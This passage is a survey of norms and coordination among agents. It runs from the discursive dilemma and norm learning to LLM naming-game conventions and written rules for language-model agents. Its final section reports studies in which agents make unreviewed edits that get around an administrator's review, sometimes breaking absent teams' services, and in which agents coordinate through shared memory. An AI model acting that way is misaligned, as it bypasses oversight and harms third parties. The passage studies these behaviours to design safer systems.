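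If agents that have to act together agree only on specific acts, they know what they may do in the situations they have discussed but have little guidance in others. An abstract principle also covers new situations, but two agents can derive different sets of permitted actions from it, and the resulting combinations of actions may not be safe.

### A vote on the action and a vote on the reasons

Even agents that share an exact rule can get different results depending on whether they combine their verdicts or their beliefs. Suppose three agents may release a set of medical data only if the patients consented and the release is harmless. They judge the facts as follows:

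| | Did the patients consent? | Is release harmless? | May we release the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If each agent applies the rule to its own beliefs and they vote on the action, they refuse to release the data by two votes to one. If they first adopt the majority's belief on each question and then apply the rule, they release it. The two methods give opposite results even though every agent has reasoned correctly, a problem the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the *discursive dilemma*.

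List and Pettit also proved that a voting method will sometimes give a group inconsistent or incomplete judgements on linked questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives all members equal weight and treats every question the same way. Pooling the agents' beliefs avoids the contradiction only by treating the questions differently, since the agents vote on consent and harm but derive the answer about release.

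Neither procedure is right by default, because they make different mistakes. Suppose each agent answers each question correctly four times in five, and all their errors are independent. The following table shows how often the data gets out under four procedures:

| Procedure | Both conditions hold | Patients consented, but release is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent may release its own copy | 95% | 41% |
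| Pool the majority belief on each question | 80% | 9% |
| Take a majority vote on release | 70% | 7% |
| Release only if all three agree | 26% | 0.4% |

Pooling beliefs releases more of the data that researchers may properly use, but also slightly more of the harmful data. If a leak could ruin a patient's life, a vote on the action may be better, and a veto for each agent better still. If the data could help doctors stop an epidemic, pooling may be worth the extra risk. In the first row, agents hold separate copies and don't combine anything, so one overconfident agent is enough to release the data, however many others would have refused.

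These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all three agents consulted the same faulty consent register, counting their votes would add little. A majority vote also combines the agents' beliefs without sharing the evidence behind them. Agent 3 may doubt that the patients consented because it has seen a letter withdrawing their consent. A vote would override the one agent that knew the truth, whereas showing the others the letter would probably change their minds.

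### Cases that nobody has discussed

People who agree on a set of cases for different reasons may disagree on the next one. In one of Sunstein's examples, some people want to protect endangered species because they believe in a duty to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because the species may provide medicines. If an endangered beetle plays no part in any ecosystem and scientists have already studied its chemistry completely, only those who believe in a duty to nature still have a reason to save it. The group's earlier agreement doesn't settle whether to protect the beetle.

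The Commission couldn't examine every future study, so others had to apply its guidance. According to *Public Moral Discourse*, a central recommendation was to establish Institutional Review Boards, committees that check whether research protects its subjects. Most board members had never taken part in the Commission's discussions, and two boards can read the same guidance and reach opposite verdicts on the same study. Sunstein describes the same kind of delegation in regulation, where legislators agree that a standard must be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety" and leave others to decide what that means.

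Toulmin's history of Roman law suggests why a small group can manage without explicit rules while a large system struggles to. The judges of early Rome ruled without citing rules or even reasons. This worked because the city was small, its people shared a tradition of what was fair, and they trusted the judges. As cases increased, Rome brought in junior judges who did not have that trust, and it needed rules to keep their decisions consistent.

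Toulmin nevertheless thinks that modern institutions rely too much on rules. He describes a disabled woman whose benefits didn't cover her rent and food, so she ran a telephone answering service from her bed. The welfare office cut her benefits and demanded some of the money back. A television reporter called for an extra rule to prevent such cases, but Toulmin would rather have given officials discretion to make exceptions. Discretion helps when a rule fits a case badly, but it makes officials' decisions harder to predict, and agents that coordinate through a rule need to predict each other.

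### What counts as harm

Agreement on a principle may also hide disagreement about what its words mean. The *Belmont Report* lists five accepted ways to divide benefits and burdens justly: equally, or according to need, effort, contribution to society or merit. If a hospital has ten places in a promising drug trial, a lottery would satisfy the first, and choosing the sickest patients would satisfy the second. Two administrators who both promise to be "just" could therefore choose entirely different patients.

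The meaning of "harm" is no clearer. The report observes that doctors have to learn what is harmful in order to avoid it, and that learning this may expose people to risk. The American Humanist Association notes that the word becomes ambiguous in cases of death and dying. Keeping a patient alive may harm them if they are in pain and want to die.

Harm can also depend on what others do. Suppose one hospital releases its patients' diagnoses, ages and postcodes, while another releases the same patients' names, ages and postcodes. Anyone with both lists can work out who has which illness. Each hospital might reasonably judge its own release harmless, but the combination is harmful, so the rule "do no harm" fails the product condition. A rule against releasing postcodes would make that particular match harder and need less interpretation.

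*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) explains why familiar moral rules are so often vague. People pass on sayings such as "do unto others as you would have them do unto you" because they are easy to remember, but a rule short enough to remember usually can't contain the exceptions that complicated situations need. The paper calls this the "poverty of proverbs" and contrasts proverbs with laws, which people write down in precise language and interpret through courts.

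Leibo and colleagues cite two contrary studies, by Santos and colleagues (2018) and Yaman and colleagues (2023), in which simpler norms promoted more cooperation in abstract games. They reply that the games were too simple to represent real life, and that communities managing fisheries, forests and groundwater need detailed rules suited to each resource. Both findings could be true, since detail adds little to a rule when there are few situations to distinguish.

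### People outside the agreement

The Commission's agreement covered only its members, but it made recommendations about people who were not members, including prisoners and children. The *Belmont Report* lists the commissioners as doctors, professors, lawyers and the president of the National Council of Negro Women. It lists none of them as a prisoner, and none was a child. A member may understand a prisoner's interests very well, but the prisoner still can't veto the recommendations.

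A group can fully satisfy the product condition while leaving outsiders' injuries out of its definition of safety. The report's own history includes a serious example. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, researchers observed the untreated disease in poor, rural Black men and, to keep the study going, withheld an effective treatment long after it had become generally available. Agreement among the researchers did not protect these men.

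Agreement without reasons makes such omissions harder to notice. Leibo and colleagues discuss experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others in which people condemned an act, such as eating a pet dog that had already died, but couldn't say what was wrong with it. They rejected one reason after another but kept their verdict. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to *implicit norms*, standards that people recognise in particular cases but can't state precisely. Implicit norms could also explain why the commissioners agreed so easily. But people can share prejudices as well as insights, and societies that practised slavery considered it appropriate. Asking for reasons is one way to find out whether an agreement rests on insight or prejudice, even if the members never agree on them.

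### AI and lasting disagreement

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, apply similar ideas to artificial intelligence. They think societies stay together because they have ways to settle conflicts, such as courts and legislatures, and not because their members want the same things. They object to the view that AI developers should look for one set of values that everyone shares underneath their disagreements. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together.

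In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call the assumption behind the search for common values the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing. The paper proposes to do without this axiom and treats disagreement as permanent. People can still obey a rule they dislike because they accept the procedure that produced it, fear punishment, benefit from the rule or obey out of habit.

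An AI system should therefore do what is *appropriate* in its setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. The 2025 paper proposes four design principles:

1. Systems should have detailed information about the situation in which they operate.
2. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
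3. Systems should keep adjusting to approval and disapproval as norms change.
4. Several overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share control.

This approach requires less agreement about values but more information about context. An assistant may need to know a user's location and social role, which raises the same privacy problem as pooling. The 2024 paper suggests that communities could partly remedy this by running their own specialised assistants. A user who opens a comedy app, for example, has already revealed the relevant context by choosing it.

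Leibo and colleagues are more confident that disagreement is permanent than their evidence justifies. They point out that real disagreements often survive education and debate. But the axiom is about ideal conditions that nobody has observed, so its defenders can accept this evidence and still hold it. The evidence does support the weaker claim that developers shouldn't wait for people to agree.

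The paper also argues that standards of evidence vary between cultures, and it largely rejects the distinction between fact and opinion. This is a problem for shared rules, which work only if agents agree on the facts that trigger them. In practice, the paper still separates disputes that better information might resolve from conflicts between values, and its proposals seem to depend on that distinction.

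Another objection is that the approach leads to relativism, where any community's norms are as good as any other's. Leibo and colleagues reply that people can rigorously study which methods of settling conflict work, whatever each community's norms are. They also accept widely held procedural norms and condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, though they regard these as human creations, not timeless truths. This position is closer to Rawls's overlapping consensus than the rejection of shared values might suggest.

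The limits on customisation remain unsettled. The 2024 paper gives the example of an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. It proposes that the provider of the underlying model should maintain basic safeguards while communities adjust the rest. Someone then has to decide which safeguards are basic, and the paper says there is no single answer. A community can also agree on norms that harm people outside it, as the Tuskegee researchers did.

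The approach also depends on AI systems responding to approval and disapproval. In case a system becomes powerful enough to manipulate or ignore this feedback, Leibo and colleagues say designers should build decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but the paper doesn't describe one. The 2024 paper offers more practical precautions, prompted by Tay, a chatbot that a group of users deliberately taught to speak offensively. Developers can check whether the people giving feedback are trustworthy, and test a newly learned norm before the system acts on it. These precautions address manipulation by users rather than by the system.

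For that second problem, Leibo and colleagues rely on keeping power divided, so that no person, company, AI system or coalition can dominate the rest. They doubt that anyone can reliably remove the desire for power from every AI system, and would put more effort into institutions that monitor and punish abuses of power. People who expect one system to become far more capable than all the others will find this inadequate, because a penalty deters only an agent that others can still punish. They would want the system to have acceptable goals before it became that capable, which again raises the question of whose values those goals should reflect.

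## Agents that infer the rules from one another's behaviour

Most groups that share a norm have never met to discuss it, unlike the members of the National Commission, who discussed their cases for nearly four years. New employees learn who may interrupt whom and which mugs not to use by watching their colleagues. Artificial agents have to learn in a similar way when no designer has fixed the rules in advance.

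A designer can't always write the rules in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, describe factory robots that join parts with one of two types of attachment widget. Either type works, but if two robots use different types, an expensive conversion is needed. The widgets came out two years after the robots were built, so the designer couldn't have written "use type A", but could have given the robots a general method for learning from experience.

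Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a method called *highest cumulative reward*. Robots meet in random pairs, and each gains a point if their choices match and loses a point if they don't. A robot switches to the other option as soon as that option has earned it more in total. For example, a robot that uses option A might meet two users of A and then three users of B. It has earned −1 from A and 0 from B, which it has never tried, so it switches to B. The robot doesn't need information about who the others are or which option most of them use.

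Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the robots will almost certainly settle on one option if they keep meeting long enough, and that once they do, they will never leave it. They also prove that no method based only on a robot's own actions and rewards can reliably get *n* robots to settle in fewer than about *n* log *n* meetings. The rough reason is that a robot that starts with the wrong option can't change until it meets another robot, and random pairing takes a while to reach them all.

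In simulations with 100 agents, the method came close to this limit, but it was far too slow to be practical in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by breaking the convention. A long memory could also be a disadvantage, probably because old experiences mislead an agent once the others have changed their behaviour. When agents erased their memory after every switch, more than 85 per cent of them agreed within 800 meetings in 3,298 of 4,000 trials, compared with 3,010 when they remembered everything.

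### Learning from what others refrain from

The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) form beliefs about rules, whereas the factory robots learn only which widget earns a reward. Each agent assumes that the group shares a set of norms and that most members comply while pursuing their own interests, but it doesn't know what the norms are. If a hungry agent walks past ripe apples without picking any, an observer has some evidence that a norm forbids picking them.

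The experiments take place in a simulated orchard. An agent gains a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster where more apples are nearby, but more slowly when the nearby river is dirty. Colours mark each agent's territory, though nothing physically stops the others from entering. Each agent also looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

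Some norms in the orchard are prohibitions, such as "don't take apples from someone else's territory". Others are obligations, which have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent dirty must clean it within 20 steps. Agents normally collect apples while obeying the prohibitions. When an obligation applies, they plan how to fulfil it and then go back to collecting apples.

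A learner starts with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a probability of 5 per cent. It works out how likely the others' actions would be if they were planning under a given rule, and updates its belief in that rule by Bayes' theorem. Two simplifications keep this manageable:

- The learner assumes that the others know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to estimate what they believe about them.
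- It judges each rule separately. Otherwise it would have to compare 2⁶⁸ possible sets of rules, or about 300 billion billion.

These agents share far more information than the robots under Traffic Law 1. They see the full state of the orchard and everything the others do. A learner also needs a reasonably accurate model of what the others want, because an agent that dislikes apples would leave them alone whether or not a norm forbade taking them. The agents differ mainly in their beliefs about the norms.

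### Five agents pass a tree

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a rule forbids picking from a certain tree. An agent that passes the tree leaves the apples alone with probability 0.95 if the rule exists and 0.5 if it doesn't. The newcomer sees five agents pass without picking any. Its belief that the rule exists is now

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95^5}{0.2 \times 0.95^5 + 0.8 \times 0.5^5} = \frac{0.155}{0.155 + 0.025} \approx 0.86$$

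Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If a sixth agent picks an apple, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were and the belief drops to 0.38.

In the experiments where a learner watched experienced agents, it followed a rule only once its belief in the rule reached 95 per cent. The newcomer at the tree would need seven observations to reach that level, or ten if it started from 5 per cent. Until then, it may pick the apples. If the rule protected other agents from injury, their safety would not be guaranteed during this time.

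Now suppose there is no rule, but the apples are unripe and every agent except the newcomer knows it. The others would leave the apples alone with probability 0.95 whether or not a rule existed, so their restraint is not evidence of one, and the newcomer's belief in a rule should stay at 0.2. But if the newcomer still assumes that agents without a rule would pick apples half the time, its belief rises to 0.86 after five observations and 0.99 after ten.

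The newcomer reasoned correctly from a faulty world model, and telling it that the apples are unripe would correct the mistake. Agents that infer norms from behaviour therefore have to agree on the facts that could explain that behaviour, including facts that aren't part of the norm. An agent that is given the rule doesn't have this problem.

### Real norms and imagined ones

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method by having one learner watch three experienced agents that followed five norms. After 300 steps, the learner had found 83 per cent of the norms on average, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps, according to the paper. But only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were norms that the other agents followed. These averages suggest that it typically believed in about 13 rules, of which only four were correct.

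Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones. If cleaners must clean the river when it is 30 per cent dirty, their behaviour also fits a rule that sets the limit at 40 per cent. The learner judged each rule separately, so it didn't account for one rule explaining the other. It also inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. The other agents had no such rule, but regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so the learner had no evidence against it.

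The learner also missed a real norm, that farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples. Paying meant running after the cleaner, and farmers often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence against the norm and ended with an average belief of only 0.4 in it.

When the experienced agents followed the real norms, the group collected more apples and fewer fields dried out. Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river. Prohibitions on picking where apples were scarce had little effect, possibly because the agents gave up about as many apples as these rules saved.

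### Punishment as evidence

Punishments can help a learner tell a norm from a coincidence. Agents might all avoid a tree because its apples are unripe, but that wouldn't explain why they punish anyone who picks from it. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents show disapproval by zapping each other with a beam. Every agent learns about each zap and each time an agent could have zapped another but didn't. Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier to predict which behaviour the group will punish. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punishes.

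The agents don't share their rewards or their decision-making software, which suits companies that want to keep these secret. Human drivers could take part too, since they already honk at bad driving. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the learned norms reduced free-riding and raised the average reward in two simulated problems where agents could benefit from others' work without contributing. But the method strengthens whatever pattern appears early in training, which may not be the best one.

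Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents never punish anyone. They comply because their designers subtract 1 from an agent's reward each time it violates a prohibition, as much as an apple is worth. The paper argues that designers can often build a motive to comply into their machines. When agents come from different makers, every maker has to build in that motive.

### How a group forgets its duties

A norm that agents learn by observation lasts only if newcomers see enough of it. To test this, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put six agents with limited lifespans in the orchard, two for each role. Three of these agents knew the norms. Whenever an agent died, a newcomer with little belief in any norm replaced it.

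The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. A newcomer could learn it from all five other agents. Obligations didn't reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps. A new cleaner could learn its duties from only one other agent, and only when the river was dirty.

The agents' way of handling uncertainty probably made this worse. In this experiment, every ten steps they chose at random which norms to follow, in proportion to their beliefs. Suppose a cleaner's belief in its duty is 0.6, and reaching and cleaning the river takes 20 steps. It has to choose the duty twice in a row, which happens only 36 per cent of the time. Otherwise it gives up and goes back to collecting apples. Agents watching it then see less cleaning and become less confident that the duty exists, so the next generation cleans even less, and the group can lose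 the norm without any agent deciding to abandon it.

Norms can also arise without experienced agents to learn from. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together on their own, the learners tried out possible rules, saw each other apparently complying, and became more confident in those rules. They eventually agreed on several norms, but many of these served no purpose. In what appear to be six of the 13 runs, the agents came to believe that they must not move while facing east. A useful rule, that egalitarians must clean the river, seems to have emerged in eight.

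### Language models choose a name

Groups of language models can also settle on a convention that nobody designed. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents play the *naming game*, which researchers also use to study conventions among people. Two agents from a population of 24 meet at random, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The instructions never mention a population, so the agents have no reason to seek agreement beyond the current pair.

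The whole population still settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. With three of the models, it did so within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many meetings as there are agents. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By an agent's third meeting, the share choosing M had risen to 56.3 per cent, and populations tended to settle on M. The researchers call this *collective bias* because agents tested alone don't show it.

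The cause is how the model responds to a mixed history. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each agent therefore has its own bias between the two letters, but only after it has seen both in use, so a test with an empty memory can't detect it. Developers could look for such biases by testing a single agent with many histories.

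*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can also override the preferences of individual agents. The effect depends on group size. Above a certain size, chance plays hardly any role and the starting conditions determine which convention wins. Tests on a small group may therefore be misleading about how a large one will behave.

### Did the models already know the answer?

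Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerged spontaneously. The training data of language models probably includes research on coordination games, so the models may be reproducing its results. Barrie and Törnberg prompted 14 models with a description of the game and a question about what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy. Many also predicted that the players would end up agreeing.

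In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues report that when they asked the models how many opponents they faced, the models always answered one. A player with a single partner should stick to the first letter that works. If every agent did this, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population might never agree. The research literature also doesn't specify whether Q or M should win. These are good reasons to think that interaction matters, although the models' training may still have made agreement easier.

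Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with 12 other models. The agents seemed to agree with hardly any negotiation because they tended to favour the same names from the start, but they had all seen the list of names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for every agent, so this problem doesn't explain their results.

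A shared preference for certain names works much like a rule the makers installed beforehand. It helps agents built on the same model, but agents built on different models may not share it. Ashery and colleagues used only one model in each population and left mixed populations for future work.

Small changes in wording can also matter. In one of Bin Tareaf's models, conventions stopped forming when a table replaced the sentence describing an agent's character. Even so, across 9,115 runs of several games, the formation of conventions was the only finding Bin Tareaf rated robust.

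### How few agents can change a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority could overturn an established convention by adding agents that always played the other letter. Experiments with people suggest that such a minority has to make up about 25 per cent of the group. Among language models, the figure ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Fewer of these agents were needed to move a population to the letter its model favoured than to move it away. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter even when no such agents were added.

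These agents could meet anyone in the population. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that could meet only their neighbours in a network. Running a language model for every meeting would have cost too much, so they used recorded choice probabilities from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. This let them study populations of up to 100,000 agents.

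The network usually affected the speed of agreement more than the outcome. Agents with only four neighbours each took up to 12 times as long to agree as agents that could meet anyone. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. In one exception, GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" in large populations where anyone could meet anyone, but always on "he" in populations of 100,000 with four neighbours each.

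The position of the committed agents mattered a great deal. On a network where a few agents had many connections, these were the median shares needed to overturn a convention:

| Position of the committed agents | Share of the population needed |
|---|---|
| The best-connected agents | 3% |
| Random | 16% |
| The least-connected agents | 35% |

For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn when agents were connected in a network than when any agent could meet any other. A test without a network may therefore make a convention look more secure than it is. The exact percentages may not apply to today's agents, because newer models have surpassed the four used in the simulations and the agents chose between only two words.

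### A shared norm and a safe norm

In the naming game, agents succeed whenever they choose the same letter, so any shared convention is a good one. Most norms, however, can be shared without being good. A norm is *shared* if the agents hold and follow it, and *safe* if it meets the product condition. If every driver in a town follows the car ahead at five metres, the norm is shared and a newcomer will soon learn it, but it won't leave the newcomer enough room to stop.

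The orchard agents may have made a mistake of this kind. In about eight of the 13 runs without experienced agents, they agreed that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. If the river became that dirty, agents that obeyed this norm would stand still instead of going to clean it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that an agent's built-in reluctance to break norms can also stabilise harmful ones. Agents that weighed the consequences might abandon such a norm, but they would be harder for others to predict.

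Large groups don't necessarily correct such errors. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority's opinion influences an agent in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, this influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agent's own bias had less effect. The paper concludes that large groups are probably at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as groups of 50.

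Agents also learn little about rare situations by watching one another. A newcomer may watch robots use a corridor for months and never see what they do in a fire. Several rules fit everything it has seen, so two newcomers can adopt different ones and not notice until a fire starts.

Before the agents start to learn, a designer could reduce these risks by removing any norm that fails the product condition, much as Adalat and colleagues certify contracts before their agents choose among them. The agents could then settle on any remaining norm without endangering each other. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated their 68 candidate norms by combining conditions and actions, and didn't test whether each was safe.

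This works only once the agents have all settled on the same norm, since "keep left" and "keep right" would both pass the check. Suppose 10 per cent of the robots in a large building always keep left, too few to change the convention, while the rest keep right. If robots meet at random, 18 per cent of encounters are still between a robot that keeps left and one that keeps right. Agents in the naming game lose 50 points each when they fail to match, but robots in a corridor can crash.

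## Language-model agents under written rules

Designers can write rules for language-model agents in ordinary English. The agents can read these rules without special programming and don't have to infer them by watching each other. A company can give agents the same rules as its employees, such as a ban on changing another team's files without a review. But each agent decides for itself what a rule means and when it applies, and the rule may have a loophole its author didn't foresee.

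### Helping a colleague past the reviewer

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, had pairs of language-model agents work as software engineers on shared code. Each agent owned some of the files, and the platform blocked it from changing files owned by others. An agent that needed such a change had to send a request to an administrator, who would review it.

Suppose Alice needs a new value in a settings file that Bob owns, and the administrator doesn't answer. Alice can't continue, but Bob has permission to edit the file. If he makes the change for her, nobody has checked whether it breaks a service that a third team runs. Choudhury and colleagues call this a *favour*, meaning an unreviewed change that another agent's task needs and the helper's own task does not.

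Their main test, FavorBench, uses ten small synthetic code repositories. Each contains two services that belong to the agents and three that belong to absent teams. In each run, both agents work through 12 tasks. The administrator answers requests during the first two and is silent for the other ten. Agents score points only for their own tasks. Only one agent ever needs changes to the other's files, so the helper can't expect a favour in return.

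Half of the last ten tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service. One trap involves a list of payment statuses that the software numbers by position. If Bob inserts a new status in the middle, the later ones get new numbers, and services that rely on the old numbers fail. Adding the status at the end does no harm, and every other trap also has a harmless solution. The tests that the agents can run still pass after a harmful change, so the agents see no sign of the damage.

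Choudhury and colleagues also adapted CooperBench, a test that uses feature requests from real open-source projects. It has no absent teams, so it measures favours but not harm. These are the results for four models when the first two FavorBench tasks contained no traps:

| Model | FavorBench tasks with a favour | Favours the helper volunteered | Favours on trap tasks that did harm | CooperBench tasks with a favour |
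|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2% | 45.0% | 49.7% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 89.4% | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% | 28.2% | 75.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29.0% | 22.1% | 0% | 89.0% |

Claude agents did the fewest favours in FavorBench and the most in CooperBench, so a model's restraint in one setting does little to predict its behaviour in another. When Claude agents helped in FavorBench, they nearly always found the harmless solution. Agents rarely refused openly, whichever model they ran on. Those that did no favour usually took no action or endorsed the change in words without making it.

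In another version of FavorBench, the first two tasks were traps, and the administrator rejected harmful requests. The share of later favours that did harm fell from 49.7 to 25.0 per cent for GPT and from 75.2 to 42.5 per cent for Gemini. The agents apparently learned what to look out for from seeing a couple of rejections.

These results are weaker evidence of disobedience than they may seem. Under the instructions, the administrator makes changes to other people's files. Bob defeated the purpose of the review by helping Alice, but nothing explicitly prohibited him from changing his own files when a colleague needed it.

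Alice also had no other way to finish her task because the administrator was silent. When the administrator was available throughout, GPT agents did no favours, and requesters completed 93 per cent of their tasks, compared with 54 per cent when the administrator fell silent.

### Limiting requests and limiting edits

Choudhury and colleagues then added explicit rules to the agents' instructions. One told them to ask only the administrator for changes to files they didn't own, and never another engineer. The other told them not to make, approve or agree to any change that their own task didn't need, even if another engineer asked. A further group received both rules. The researchers also tested agents without extra rules but with private messages in place of the shared channel. They ran each condition 20 times with GPT-6-Luna:

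| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Requester's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 86% | 86% |
| Ask only the administrator | 61% | 61% |
| Do only your own task | 0% | 0% |
| Both rules | 0% | 0% |
| No extra rule and no shared channel | 20% | 20% |

The first figure is higher than GPT's 70.2 per cent in the main test, probably because the agents in these runs received more informative error messages.

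Agents always obeyed the rule about requests, and none asked an owner for a change. But requests to the administrator also appeared in a channel that both agents could read, so Bob saw what Alice needed and made the change unasked. Without the rule, helpers did favours on request in about 34 per cent of tasks and volunteered them in about 52 per cent. With the rule, they volunteered them in 61 per cent. This increase made up for about a quarter of the favours that the rule prevented. On trap tasks, about 44 per cent of favours did harm, with or without the rule.

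The rule about edits worked better because a favour can happen without a request but not without an edit. Let *T*ⱼ be the set of files and settings that agent *j* has to change for its own task, and let *W*(*a*) be the set that an action *a* changes. The rule permits agent *j* to take action *a* without review only if

$$W(a) \subseteq T_j$$

Choudhury and colleagues treat this as a social law in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense. They prove that it prevents harm to third parties if the reviewer approves only harmless changes and agents do no harm when making the changes their own tasks require. Each agent can check its own edits without knowing what the others are doing. But the assumption about agents' own tasks must hold whatever the other agents have already changed, because two tasks that are harmless separately could break a service together.

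The law prevented every favour, but it also left all the requesters' tasks unfinished, because the only other way to get a change was through the administrator, who did not reply. Most of the help the law ruled out was harmless. Without the law, fewer than half of the favours on trap tasks did harm, and half of the tasks weren't traps, so probably about four favours in five were harmless.

A less restrictive law would let an agent help if a reliable check showed that the change was harmless. Choudhury and colleagues describe such a law but didn't test it. They tested milder measures in runs made up entirely of trap tasks. With no extra measure, agents did favours in 77.5 per cent of these tasks, and 43.9 per cent of the favours did harm, which is 34 harmful favours per 100 tasks.

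Deducting points from both agents for each failed test belonging to an absent team reduced this to 17. Telling the agents after each task exactly which change had caused a failure reduced it to 18. Neither measure guarantees that agents will avoid these failures. The penalty also made agents help less often, in 70.5 per cent of tasks. With the feedback, they helped in 87 per cent and chose safer ways to do it.

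Owners also did fewer favours when they had less time. With the usual 15 turns per task, the favour rate was 86 per cent. It fell to 43 per cent with eight turns and to zero with four. An explicit instruction to help raised the rate to 87 per cent even with four turns, so the owners had been able to help but had put their own work first. A safety test that keeps agents short of time may therefore miss favours they would do when less busy.

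### What agents learn from a shared channel

Without the shared channel, agents could still write to each other privately. Requesters asked owners for changes almost as often as before, in 38 per cent of tasks instead of 42.5. But owners no longer saw requests addressed to the administrator, so they never volunteered, and the favour rate fell from 86 to 20 per cent. A third of the remaining favours on trap tasks did harm.

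In most of the earlier cases, more shared information would have made the agents safer. Here, Bob learned from the shared channel what Alice needed and how to help her get around the review. To help safely, he needed information about the services of absent teams, which the channel didn't provide.

Agents can also exchange information through a channel that they haven't been told is one. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared memory store, which each agent's instructions described as its own scratch space. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation, and no instruction mentioned other agents. The two succeeded together only by using the store. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend that designers treat any shared memory as a communication channel, divide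 it between agents and log its use. Isolation matters because unauthorised coordination can do serious damage, as in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which Choudhury and colleagues cite.

### One sentence, many readings

Unlike a formal action filter, which checks each action by the same fixed procedure, a sentence in an agent's instructions only influences what the agent chooses to do. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) explains why classical coordination methods don't carry over easily to language-model agents. A language model may respond differently to the same input, and its messages have no guaranteed format. Their meaning can also shift over several exchanges without an obvious error in any one of them.

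One remedy is to write the rules in a formal language. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) gives each rule four parts: who has the obligation, to whom, under what condition, and what they must do. For example, once the coding agent has marked a task as implemented, the testing agent must test it for privacy leaks. A program can check whether the condition holds and whether the test took place.

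In this design, language models still translate people's informal instructions into formal commitments. They can misread an instruction, but the agents then at least share the same misreading. Dam and colleagues have built parts of the system but give no results for it.

Agents that follow a rule written in ordinary language have to recognise when someone is breaking it. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested this with 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about everyday norms, such as knocking before entering a room. Five models answered eight questions about each, including what the norm was and whether anyone had violated it. Their answers matched those of human judges 95.33 per cent of the time for the stories and 83.58 per cent for the comic strips. The best model, GPT-4o, reached 98.75 and 92.5 per cent.

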